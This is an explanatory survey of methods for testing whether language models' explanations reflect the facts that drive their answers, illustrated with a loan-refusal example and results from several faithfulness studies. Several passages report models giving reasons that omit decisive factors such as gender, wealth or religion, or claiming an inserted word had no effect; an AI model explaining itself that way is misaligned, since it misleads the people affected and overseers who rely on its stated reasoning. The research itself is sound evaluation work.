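The model writes G texts about each of P cases. It is then given every text together with every case, including the wrong ones. For each pair, the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens shows how likely the model would have been to write that text about that case. These sums form a matrix with a row for each text and a column for each case.

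For the loans, let P be 4 and G be 1. Suppose each sentence in set B has a log-likelihood of −10 with its own application and −20 with any other.

| Text from set B | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…three missed payments" | −10 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| "…two months in the job" | −20 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| "…debts at 60% of income" | −20 | −20 | −10 | −20 |
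| "…an unverified address" | −20 | −20 | −20 | −10 |

*Retrieval accuracy* is the share of texts whose highest value is in the column of their own case. Set B scores 100%. In set A, the values in each row are all equal, because the sentence about lending standards is equally likely for all four applicants, so choosing a column is a guess that is right 25% of the time. With P cases, the chance level is 1/P, or 1.56% for 64 cases.

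Retrieval accuracy only registers which column wins. The *matched-minus-marginal estimate* also uses the margin. The matched value is the log-likelihood of the text with its own case. The marginal value is the logarithm of the text's average likelihood over all P cases. For a sentence in set B, using natural logarithms:

- matched = −10
- marginal = log[(e^−10 + 3e^−20)/4] ≈ −11.386
- difference ≈ 1.386

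With four cases, the highest possible difference is log 4, or 2 bits. Set B's difference is about 0.0001 lower, so both round to 1.386. In set A the average over the cases equals the matched value, so the difference is 0. Set C also gets 0 and 25%, because its model is equally likely to write any of the four sentences about anyone.

Wang and colleagues usually divide both values by the length of the text. Set B's sentences have six words, so if each word is one token, the difference is 0.23 per token. If the lender pads every letter to 60 tokens with the same courtesies, the difference falls to 0.023 per token, although the letters still identify the applicants perfectly. Per-token scores are therefore hard to compare between models that write at different lengths. Wang and colleagues also list a version without this division, and others that rescale the difference by how much the marginal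 values vary within the batch.

The number and choice of cases also affect retrieval accuracy. Suppose the lender has 1,000 refused applicants, 250 for each of the four reasons. A letter about missed payments then fits 250 people, and retrieval accuracy for set B is only 0.4%, against a chance level of 0.1%. The letters provide 2 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify a person. They are still good explanations, because the lender's decisions depended on four facts and the letters state them. A higher score would require details that did not affect the decision, so the most useful amount of input dependence is often well below the maximum.

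In this method, the model that wrote the texts also does the matching. If the model behind set C gave each applicant a different fixed sentence, its own probabilities would reflect this code and it would score 100%, while a human reader with the files could only guess. The same would happen if a model consistently cited an unverified address in its letters to applicant 1. An independent reader can better judge whether the facts in a letter fit the file. The model's own probabilities require fewer resources to use during training and reflect any dependence on the case, even one that makes no sense to anyone else.

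### How well the measure tracks success

Wang and colleagues wanted a warning sign for failing training runs, so they compared their estimates with how often the models solved their tasks. The models were mainly small and were learning puzzles, mathematics and navigation. Across runs with different training settings, a rescaled version of the matched-minus-marginal estimate had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with task success, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. Entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so runs with more varied reasoning did slightly worse, if anything. When training went wrong, retrieval accuracy also fell before task success did.

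A correlation of 0.39 is useful for monitoring but leaves many exceptions, including some of the paper's own results. One experiment tested ways of leaving uninformative attempts out of training on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Choosing which puzzles to train on raised both success and input dependence. Keeping every puzzle and training on only some of the attempts at each also raised success, but the input-dependence score fell by three quarters.

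| Training on Sokoban | Success | Input-dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| Filtering whole puzzles | 23.6% | 1.80 |
| Filtering single attempts | 16.8% | 0.20 |

Retrieval accuracy can't exceed 1, so the score of 1.80 presumably comes from one of the other estimates. In another set of Sokoban runs, which does report retrieval accuracy, higher accuracy did not always go with more success. Filtering by text length gave the highest retrieval accuracy, 0.91, but that run solved only 16% of the puzzles, against 17% without a filter. The most successful run solved 45% with a retrieval accuracy of 0.36, below the unfiltered run's 0.54.

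These runs bear on whether generic text means that a model ignored the facts of a case. Sokoban can't be solved by making the same moves every time, because the layout changes. A model that does better at it while its written reasoning depends less on the puzzle is probably using information about the layout that its text does not reflect. The success rates are low and the table gives no margin of error, so this evidence is only suggestive.

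### Restated answers and copied cases

Text can also have high input dependence without explaining anything, most simply by restating the answer. Suppose there are eight equally likely applicants, half of them approved, and the model writes only "Approved" or "Refused", with no reason. The verdict rules out half the applicants, so it provides 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify one and raises retrieval accuracy from 12.5% to 25%.

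The remedy is to match explanations only among cases with the same answer. If Y is the answer and the case fully determines it, the information splits into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The first part is what the explanation reveals about the answer, and the second is what it reveals about the case beyond that. Bare verdicts carry 1 bit of the first and 0 of the second. If each of the eight applicants received a different reason, the explanations would carry 1 bit of the first and 2 bits of the second. The problem doesn't arise with the original four loans, because all of them are refusals. It can be large in datasets with mixed answers, such as e-SNLI, where the label could usually be predicted from the wording of the explanation alone.

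Comparing only cases with the same answer doesn't stop an explanation from scoring well by copying its case. A refusal letter containing the whole application is easy to match to that application, even among other refusals, but it doesn't single out the decisive fact. To remove the credit for copying, one can give the reader the case as well and test what the explanation adds. The reader then already knows which case it is, so they have to predict something else.

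### Predicting the answer

*Simulatability* is how well a reader, usually another model, can predict the answer with the help of the explanation. The gain is the reader's accuracy with the case and the explanation minus its accuracy with the case alone. An explanation that only copies the case produces no gain, because the reader already has the case. But one that only restates the answer gets the highest possible score, since a reader who sees "Refused" predicts a refusal.

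Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, review the attempts to fix this. Hase and colleagues proposed *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) in 2020. They first check whether the reader can predict the answer from the explanation without the case. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for the leaking and the non-leaking explanations and average the two results:

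LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 100 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy from 50% to 100%, while 10 others don't leak and don't help. The overall gain is 45 percentage points, but LAS is 25 because it weights the two groups equally. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

In 2022 Chen and colleagues proposed REV, which replaces accuracy with information. It uses the idea of *usable information*, which is the information that a particular family of models, V, can extract from a text. H_V(Y|C) is the lowest average surprise, measured as −log of the probability given to the correct answer, that any model in the family achieves when it sees C. The usable information that an explanation R adds to C is the reduction in surprise:

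I_V(R → Y | C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C and R)

If C is just the case, this has the same weakness as plain simulatability. REV instead lets C be a *vacuous rationale*, a sentence that combines the question and its answer. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the vacuous rationale would be that he could. An explanation should then get credit only for what it adds to this statement. But the statement already contains the answer, so the reader's surprise is near zero even without the explanation, and a good explanation can barely reduce it.

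RORA takes the leaks out of the explanation instead. Jiang and colleagues divide an explanation R into leaking parts, R_L, and the rest, and define its value as

S(R) = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

Because the two parts are usually entangled in the same sentences, simply deleting words doesn't work well. Jiang and colleagues use three steps:

1. They train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone and find the words it relies on most. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so they assume that these words are shortcuts.
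2. They have another model rewrite those words to suit each possible answer, while the true answer stays the same. The shortcut words then point to the wrong answer in some versions.
3. They train the evaluating model on all versions together and penalise it unless it works equally well on each. It has to learn to ignore the shortcuts.

The score is the average log-probability that this evaluator gives to the correct answer, minus that of a model that sees only the question.

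Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset. The human explanations listed relevant facts, for example that Chuck Norris is a person and that people can ride horses. A good measure should give these explanations high scores that change little when somebody adds "The answer is True", and give low scores to explanations that only restate the answer.

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS |
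|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question and answer as one statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| The answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined |

Only RORA puts the rows in the right order. The columns use different scales, but within its own column REV scores the bare answer highest, and LAS scores the empty restatement above the facts. RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last, though four models are too few for this to prove much.

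RORA's first step could go wrong on the loans, because a small model trained on many of set B's letters will soon learn to predict a refusal from the words "missed payments" alone. RORA might then treat the actual reason as a leak and give the letter no credit for it. The method is better suited to questions whose answers depend on a combination of facts than to decisions that a single fact can settle.

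All these scores also depend on how good the reader is at the task. A reader who knows the lender's rules can work out every verdict from the file and gains nothing from any explanation. With that reader, set B would score 0, as set A does. As reader models get better at a task, explanations can help them less.

### Predicting answers to related cases

A newer approach gives the reader both the case and the answer and asks about a different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show a predictor model another model's answer to one question, then a similar question, and ask how the other model will answer that. The predictor tries this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

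NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Suppose the predictor is given applicant 1's file and the refusal, then the same file without the missed payments and with a new telephone number. Set B's explanation implies that the second file will be approved. The explanations in sets A and C give the predictor no basis for a prediction. An explanation that copies the file or repeats the verdict shouldn't help either, because the predictor already has both.

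Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly predictions about patients, employees and bank customers. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contained information about its own criteria that no one could guess from the case and the answer. However, about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors.

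*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test in which both people and language models make the predictions. It measures the difference in accuracy with and without the explanation, which can be near zero just because people already predict well without it. NSG corrects for this by dividing the difference by the possible improvement.

NSG tests whether explanations show how a model decides. For a model that ignores the facts of the case, the most informative explanation is the same for everybody, so this kind of boilerplate can score well. If a program refuses everyone and writes "We refuse every application", a predictor who believes it will be right about every other applicant, and the sentence's NSG can be as high as 100%. But the sentence does no better than chance on any matching test, because it contains no information about which applicant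 received it.

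## Changing the case and watching the explanation

Mayne and colleagues had a predictor guess how a model would answer a slightly different question. A more direct test gives the changed case to the model itself. The tester changes only one fact and records whether the answer and the explanation change. A good explanation changes when a decisive fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. Matching tests can't isolate a fact like this because two real applicants usually differ in many respects.

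### One edited loan application

The lender's model refused applicant 1, who had missed three payments. Suppose the lender makes two altered copies of the file, one without the missed payments and one with a new telephone number, and runs the model on each. A new verdict always changes some of the wording, so a switch from "does not meet our lending standards" to "meets our lending standards" doesn't count as a changed explanation. Each copy then has four possible outcomes, because the verdict may or may not change and the explanation may or may not change.

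| Answer | Explanation | Missed payments removed | Telephone number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model used the payments, and its reasons reflect this | An irrelevant fact affected both the decision and the reasons |
| Changes | Stays the same | The model used the payments, but its reasons don't show it | An irrelevant fact affected the decision, and the reasons hide this |
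| Stays the same | Changes | The payments affected the reasons but not, on their own, the decision | The reasons vary with a fact that had no effect on the decision |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The payments affected neither | The right result |

The model behind set B should fall in the top row for the missed payments and the bottom row for the telephone number. Set A's sentence could come from a model that checks the payments and approves the edited copy, or from one that refuses everybody. Both would send applicant 1 the same letter, so only the edit would distinguish them.

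An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the fact. If applicant 1 also had debts at 60% of income, the application would fail even without the missed payments, and the model would be right to refuse both versions. The lender would have to remove both problems together to see that they mattered. A changed answer can also mislead, because a model that picks its tokens at random may give different answers to the same file. Researchers therefore set the temperature to zero or run each version many times.

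### Inserting words

Many published tests add text instead of removing it, so that the explanation of the edited case has something new to mention. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the *counterfactual test* in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained a small language model to insert words that would change another model's answer, then searched the new explanation for those words. In one e-SNLI example, the premise described a man in a black suit and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit." The model being tested judged that the premise neither implied nor contradicted this, because not all men are tall. After the small model added "blue" before "suit", the tested model switched to contradiction and explained that "A man is not a tall person." This explanation was still about height and didn't mention the colour, which had changed the answer.

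Atanasova and colleagues tested models on three datasets and found such a failure in 37% to 59% of examples for the worst-scoring model on each. An example counted if at least one of many insertions worked, so more attempts would raise these figures, and the researchers warn against reading them as overall rates of unfaithfulness. An inserted word might also work indirectly, by making the model focus on another part of the sentence. The researchers assume this is rare but did not test it.

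Their paper also has a test that rebuilds a case from its explanation. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates, which made this check possible. A program took the two clauses of "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat" as a new premise and hypothesis. The model had called the original pair neutral, but it judged that the rebuilt premise implied the rebuilt hypothesis, so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer.

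The counterfactual test can be written as a score:

CT = (answer-changing edits that the explanation mentions) / (all answer-changing edits)

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out two weaknesses in this test. A model that copies the whole case into every explanation gets a perfect score, because it never omits an inserted word. The test also registers only whether the top answer changes. An edit that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as having an effect, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

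Their *correlational counterfactual test* (CCT) measures the effect of each edit as the total shift in the model's probabilities. If P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the edit, the shift is the total variation distance:

I = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over all possible answers y. M is 1 if the explanation mentions the edit and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two over all the edits, with bars marking averages:

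CCT = Σ(I − Ī)(M − M̄) / √[Σ(I − Ī)² · Σ(M − M̄)²]

To score high, explanations must mention the edits that influence the model's decision and leave out the others. Suppose the lender takes a sound application, which the model has a 5% chance of refusing, and adds one fact at a time.

| Fact added | Refusal probability afterwards | Shift (I) | Filled template mentions it | Copied file mentions it |
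|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three missed payments | 95% | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Debts at 60% of income | 85% | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| A casual tone in the cover note | 15% | 0.10 | no | yes |
| A new telephone number | 5% | 0 | no | yes |

Only the missed payments and the debts change the verdict, and both kinds of explanation mention them, so both get a perfect CT score. The filled template has a CCT of 0.99. The copied file mentions every detail, so its mentions don't vary and can't be correlated with changes in the verdict, and its CCT is counted as 0. A model that mentioned the missed payments and the telephone number, but not the debts or the tone, would also have a CCT of 0.

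The two tests gave conflicting results when Siegel and colleagues had the largest Llama 2 model answer first and then explain. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, 24.1% of its explanations omitted a word that had changed the answer, which was better than the 29.3% on e-SNLI. But its CCT was worse on ECQA, at 0.083 compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not these had any effect.

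Both tests compare a model's outputs with each other and don't examine the computation that produced them. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that many tests of this type measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A good score is therefore limited evidence that an explanation is faithful, but a bad score is harder to dismiss. If adding a word reliably changes the answer, an explanation that omits the word has left out something that affected the answer.

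### When few edits change the answer

A random adjective rarely changes a model's mind, and this affects the scores. In a follow-up covering 75 models, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, treated the explanation as a detector of influential words. Its hit rate, H, is the share of answer-changing edits that it mentions, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other edits that it mentions. They also introduced a simpler score, the phi-CCT, which correlates mentions with whether the answer changed and doesn't need the model's probabilities. If k is the number of answer-changing edits divided by the number of other edits, then:

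phi-CCT = √k · (H − F) / √[(kH + F)(k(1 − H) + 1 − F)]

Suppose a model mentions 80% of the edits that change its answer and 20% of the rest. If half of all edits change the answer, its phi-CCT is 0.60. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B, and at that rate the same mention percentages would give a phi-CCT of 0.17. The correlation then depends mostly on not mentioning edits that leave the answer unchanged, so it favours models that write short explanations.

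To fix this, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under this curve, called F-AUROC, runs from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1 for perfect ones, and it doesn't depend on how often edits change the answer. Larger models scored higher within each family, and more accurate models also tended to do so. Siegel and colleagues caution that these were ordinary common-sense tasks, which give an accurate model little incentive to hide how it decides.

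Yes-or-no scores have a different problem when answers rarely change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both tests to models that answer questions about pictures, using thousands of image pairs in which an editing program has removed one object from the second image. Its yes-or-no score counts a failure only if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object. If 2% of removals changed the answer and the explanations never mentioned any object, the score would still be 98%. Scores were often close to their maximum, so the paper also reports how often explanations mention the object when the answer changes.

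As a control, the image study also put some pictures through the same editing program without removing anything, which shows how much the editing itself changes the answers. Removing an object had a larger effect. An equivalent control for the loans would be to have another model rewrite the file without changing any facts.

### Editing facts

Inserting "blue" or "joyous" reveals little about the facts on which real decisions turn. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. Each concept gets two numbers:

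- Its *causal effect* is the average distance between the model's answers to the altered questions and its answers to the original, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the answers are distributed identically.
- Its *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations, across the original and the altered questions, which imply that the concept influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. A model scores well if its explanations often cite the concepts that most affect its answers and rarely cite the others.

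An explanation can change when a case is edited without mentioning what was edited. Matton and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. The explanations cited traits, skills and age but never gender, and they presented the older candidate's experience as an advantage only after the swap.

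Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, one checking the oven and the other asking for help with measurements, and asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Across the dataset, both GPT models cited what people did, whether or not it affected the answer, and left out who they were. Such explanations would do well on a matching test because they contain details of the case, even though the model gives the same type of reason each time.

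GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall scores of 0.56 to 0.75 on these questions about social bias and 0.30 to 0.50 on medical exam questions. Each set had only 30 questions, so GPT-4o's 0.56 on the social bias questions could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.86.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran edit tests on loan decisions. They had seven models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic applications and used another model to propose features that might affect the outcome. For each feature, they compared the number of applications approved only with it to the number approved only without it. Random variation alone would make the two numbers roughly equal. They reported a feature if the numbers differed significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

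Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which was described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. Two Gemma models approved applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without mentioning tone.

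The effects are small, and the method depends on clean edits. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed features because the edits also changed something else. The results also depend on what counts as citing a fact. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the automatic check sometimes misclassified this as a stated reason.

A model can also make the edit itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain their answers by rewriting the case so that the answer should change, then tested whether it did. A model that refused applicant 1 might delete the missed payments, and would pass if it then approved the edited file. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size.

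### Choices and stated reasons

In most of these studies, researchers edit one fact and see whether the answer changes. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, instead inferred from hundreds of a model's choices how much each fact influenced them, and compared the results with the model's own statement of which fact was most important.

They gave models pairs of options described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In the drugs theme, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients over five years. The other themes were public policy and software. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The models replied in a single line, such as "A. Safety.", with the choice first and then the most important attribute.

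The study covered GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a thinking and a non-thinking setting. Each theme had 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing. Every problem appeared in four versions, with the attributes in different orders and the options swapped. The models answered each version three times.

For each model, setting and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic model to the choices. If p is the probability of choosing option A, then:

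log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, from −2 to 2, and β_f is the fitted weight of that attribute. Each attribute contributes β_f × d_f to the preference for A. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the fitted *driver*.

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, two levels better on durability and equal on adherence. The contributions are 1.2, −1.8, 1.0 and 0, which sum to 0.4 and give A a probability of about 60%. The driver is efficacy. If the model replies "A. Durability.", its stated reason doesn't match the driver, though durability's contribution is only 0.2 smaller than efficacy's.

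The fitted models predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems. Giving all attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes on which each option was better predicted 63.4%. The choices therefore depended on the attributes in a consistent way, and some attributes mattered more than others. The language model named the attribute that the fitted model identified as driving the choice in only 61.0% of cases. Asking it in a separate conversation to score how decisive each attribute was gave nearly the same result, 61.3%.

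The gap varied widely. GPT-5-mini with thinking named the driver in 85.2% of the policy cases. GPT-5-nano without thinking named it in only 36.8% of the software cases, even though the fitted model predicted 86.5% of its choices there.

Two control versions of the drugs theme replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

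The 61.0% figure makes some of the mismatches look more serious than they are. The driver always supports the option that the fitted model predicted, so when the language model chose the other option, a sensible reason for its choice could hardly match the driver. If nearly all the matches fall among the correctly predicted choices, the match rate for those choices is about 76%. Freedman and Toni also calculated the driver from the actual choice and sorted the cases by the driver's lead over the next attribute. Disagreement was 42.0% in the quarter of cases with the smallest lead and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Where two attributes are almost equally important, as in the drug example, naming the second is hardly an error. But even when the driver was clear, the language model named something else in about one case in nine.

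A fitted driver is only an estimate, so Freedman and Toni checked it by intervening. In three combinations of model and theme, they found 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the driver. They tested these cases without the named attribute and, separately, without the driver.

| Attribute | Choice changed when the attribute was removed | Choice changed when both options were rated medium on it |
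|---|---|---|
| Fitted driver | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| Attribute that the model named | 36.0% | 30.6% |

The driver was usually a better guide than the named attribute to what the choice depended on. The named attribute often mattered too, so many of these stated reasons were incomplete rather than simply false. The main results also held with two other statistical models and for hospital cybersecurity decisions with six attributes. For the cybersecurity decisions, the fitted models predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of two language models' choices, while the named attribute matched the driver in 64.4% and 56.0%.

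The choices were invented, each between two short profiles, and the models had to give a single attribute as their reason, though a full sentence could have mentioned two. Still, the study shows that a model's choices can follow the facts of a case more closely than its stated reasons do. Someone who read only GPT-5-nano's stated reasons for its software choices would underestimate how regularly those choices depended on the options.

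In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) report that training can narrow this gap. They first trained two small models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about 0 for one model and 0.1 for the other to about 0.55 for both. Yet when the same models had to explain their answers, they often left out the influence they could detect when asked directly, and instead wrote something generic, such as that the word did not affect the decision.

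A different training method rewarded the models for mentioning an inserted word or hint if and only if it had changed the answer. Their phi-CCT rose to between 0.40 and 0.66. Before this training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the answer, so part of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting to match those records.

### Asking for reasons can change the answer

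All these tests assume that the explanation belongs to the decision under study, but that can fail if the model gives its reasons first. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models play American survey respondents with a given political party and housing situation. They asked whether the respondents would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home, and how they would vote on it. Three models answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. For each model, each explanation format gave 360 comparisons with the choices made alone.

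| Model | Choices that differed when the explanation came second | Choices that differed when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The models sampled their answers at random, so some answers would have differed anyway. The format with the explanation second shows roughly how many. Compared with that baseline, writing the explanation first had a large effect on Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one on Phi. Gemma's average support fell by 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Phi's average hardly moved because 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so comparing averages alone would have missed the change.

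Explanations also mentioned distance more often when they came before the choice than after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Cai and colleagues treat the formats as different ways of measuring, so reasons from one format can't explain choices from another. They don't claim that mentioning distance caused the new choices.

For the lender, this means running the edited files in the same format as the real applications. If the model normally decides before giving its reasons and an auditor asks it to reason first, it may reach a different decision about applicant 1. Its explanation may then be a good account of the new decision, not the original one.

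## Removing stock phrases from written reasoning

Written reasoning comes before the answer, so a tester can edit the reasoning as well as the case given to the model. The tester removes a sentence, lets the model finish, and sees whether the answer changes. The obvious phrases to remove are those that reasoning models write on almost every problem, such as "Wait" and "Let me check".

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, searched a small model's solutions to 500 maths problems for 17 expressions of second thoughts. The model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Almost every solution contained at least one of the expressions, and "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections detected. The other 16 expressions were variants of phrases like "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", so the search missed any checking that the model expressed in different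 words.

Since nearly every solution contains "wait", the word can't help a reader match a solution to its problem. It might still help the model solve the problem, but counting how often it appears can't show whether it does. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that two models of this kind used more reflection words in wrong answers to competition problems than in right ones. But hard problems probably lead to both more reflection words and more mistakes, so the words may not have contributed to the errors.

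### How to take a phrase out

Suppose the lender's model writes "Wait, let me double-check the file" before every decision. One test is to ban the phrase. The probability of each possible next token v comes from a score z that the model gives it:

p(v) = e^(z_v) / Σ e^(z_u)

The sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. If the tester sets the score of "Wait" to minus infinity, its probability becomes zero and the model has to continue with a different token. The tester can also stop the model just before the phrase, add "The decision is", and compare the resulting answer with the one the model gives after finishing its text.

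Banning a stock phrase still lets the model check the file using different words, so an unchanged decision shows only that the model didn't need that particular phrase. Stopping the model at the phrase also prevents the check. Both tests need many cases, because if the check catches a misread figure in one file out of fifty, the other 49 decisions will be the same without it.

The tester also needs control over the text as the model generates it. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw written reasoning of their models, and that findings on small open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Most of the experiments below used open models, many of them small.

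### Banning the words

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify". They tested three models on school maths competitions, from the relatively easy AMC 2023 to the hard AIME 2025, and averaged the results of five runs. For comparison, they prompted the models to skip the reasoning.

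| Model | Condition | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | No ban | 91.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| | 17 words banned | 95.5% | 71.3% | 68.0% |
| | Told to skip reasoning | 72.5% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | No ban | 90.0% | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| | 17 words banned | 96.0% | 69.3% | 62.7% |
| | Told to skip reasoning | 80.8% | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | No ban | 97.5% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
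| | 17 words banned | 96.7% | 83.3% | 64.4% |
| | Told to skip reasoning | 59.5% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

The ban shortened the reasoning by 13% to 31%. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, mostly by very little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a two-point change there is less than one problem. Skipping the reasoning hurt accuracy far more, so the models needed much of the text but could do without these 17 words.

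Other models did worse without these words. Three smaller Qwen3 models, trained to reason by imitation, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one visual test. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained by imitation depend more on the form of the reasoning they copied. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) also warns that banning the words outright can reduce accuracy. Its own method leaves them in and uses each one as a cue to check whether the model has reasoned enough to stop.

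Banning stock words often does little harm, partly because the model still checks its work. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and verified its solution even with the 17 words banned. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked at this more systematically. They banned about 30 words in two small models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they banned ordinary words such as "near", "result" and "whole" instead. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters:

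| Words banned | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Reflection words | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |

The first two benchmarks test general reasoning and knowledge, and the other two test maths. Without the reflection words, the smaller model also did slightly better on the general tests but worse at maths, where its AIME score fell from 15.1% to 10.1%. According to another language model used as a judge, much of the larger model's output still contained reflection under the ban. In one solution, the larger model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its answer.

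Some of the gains may come simply from shorter responses. Yu and colleagues cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, so a ban that shortens the text could help a model finish before the cutoff. The limit clearly affected scores, because Zhu and colleagues allowed eight times as many tokens and got 55.8% on AIME 2024 from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

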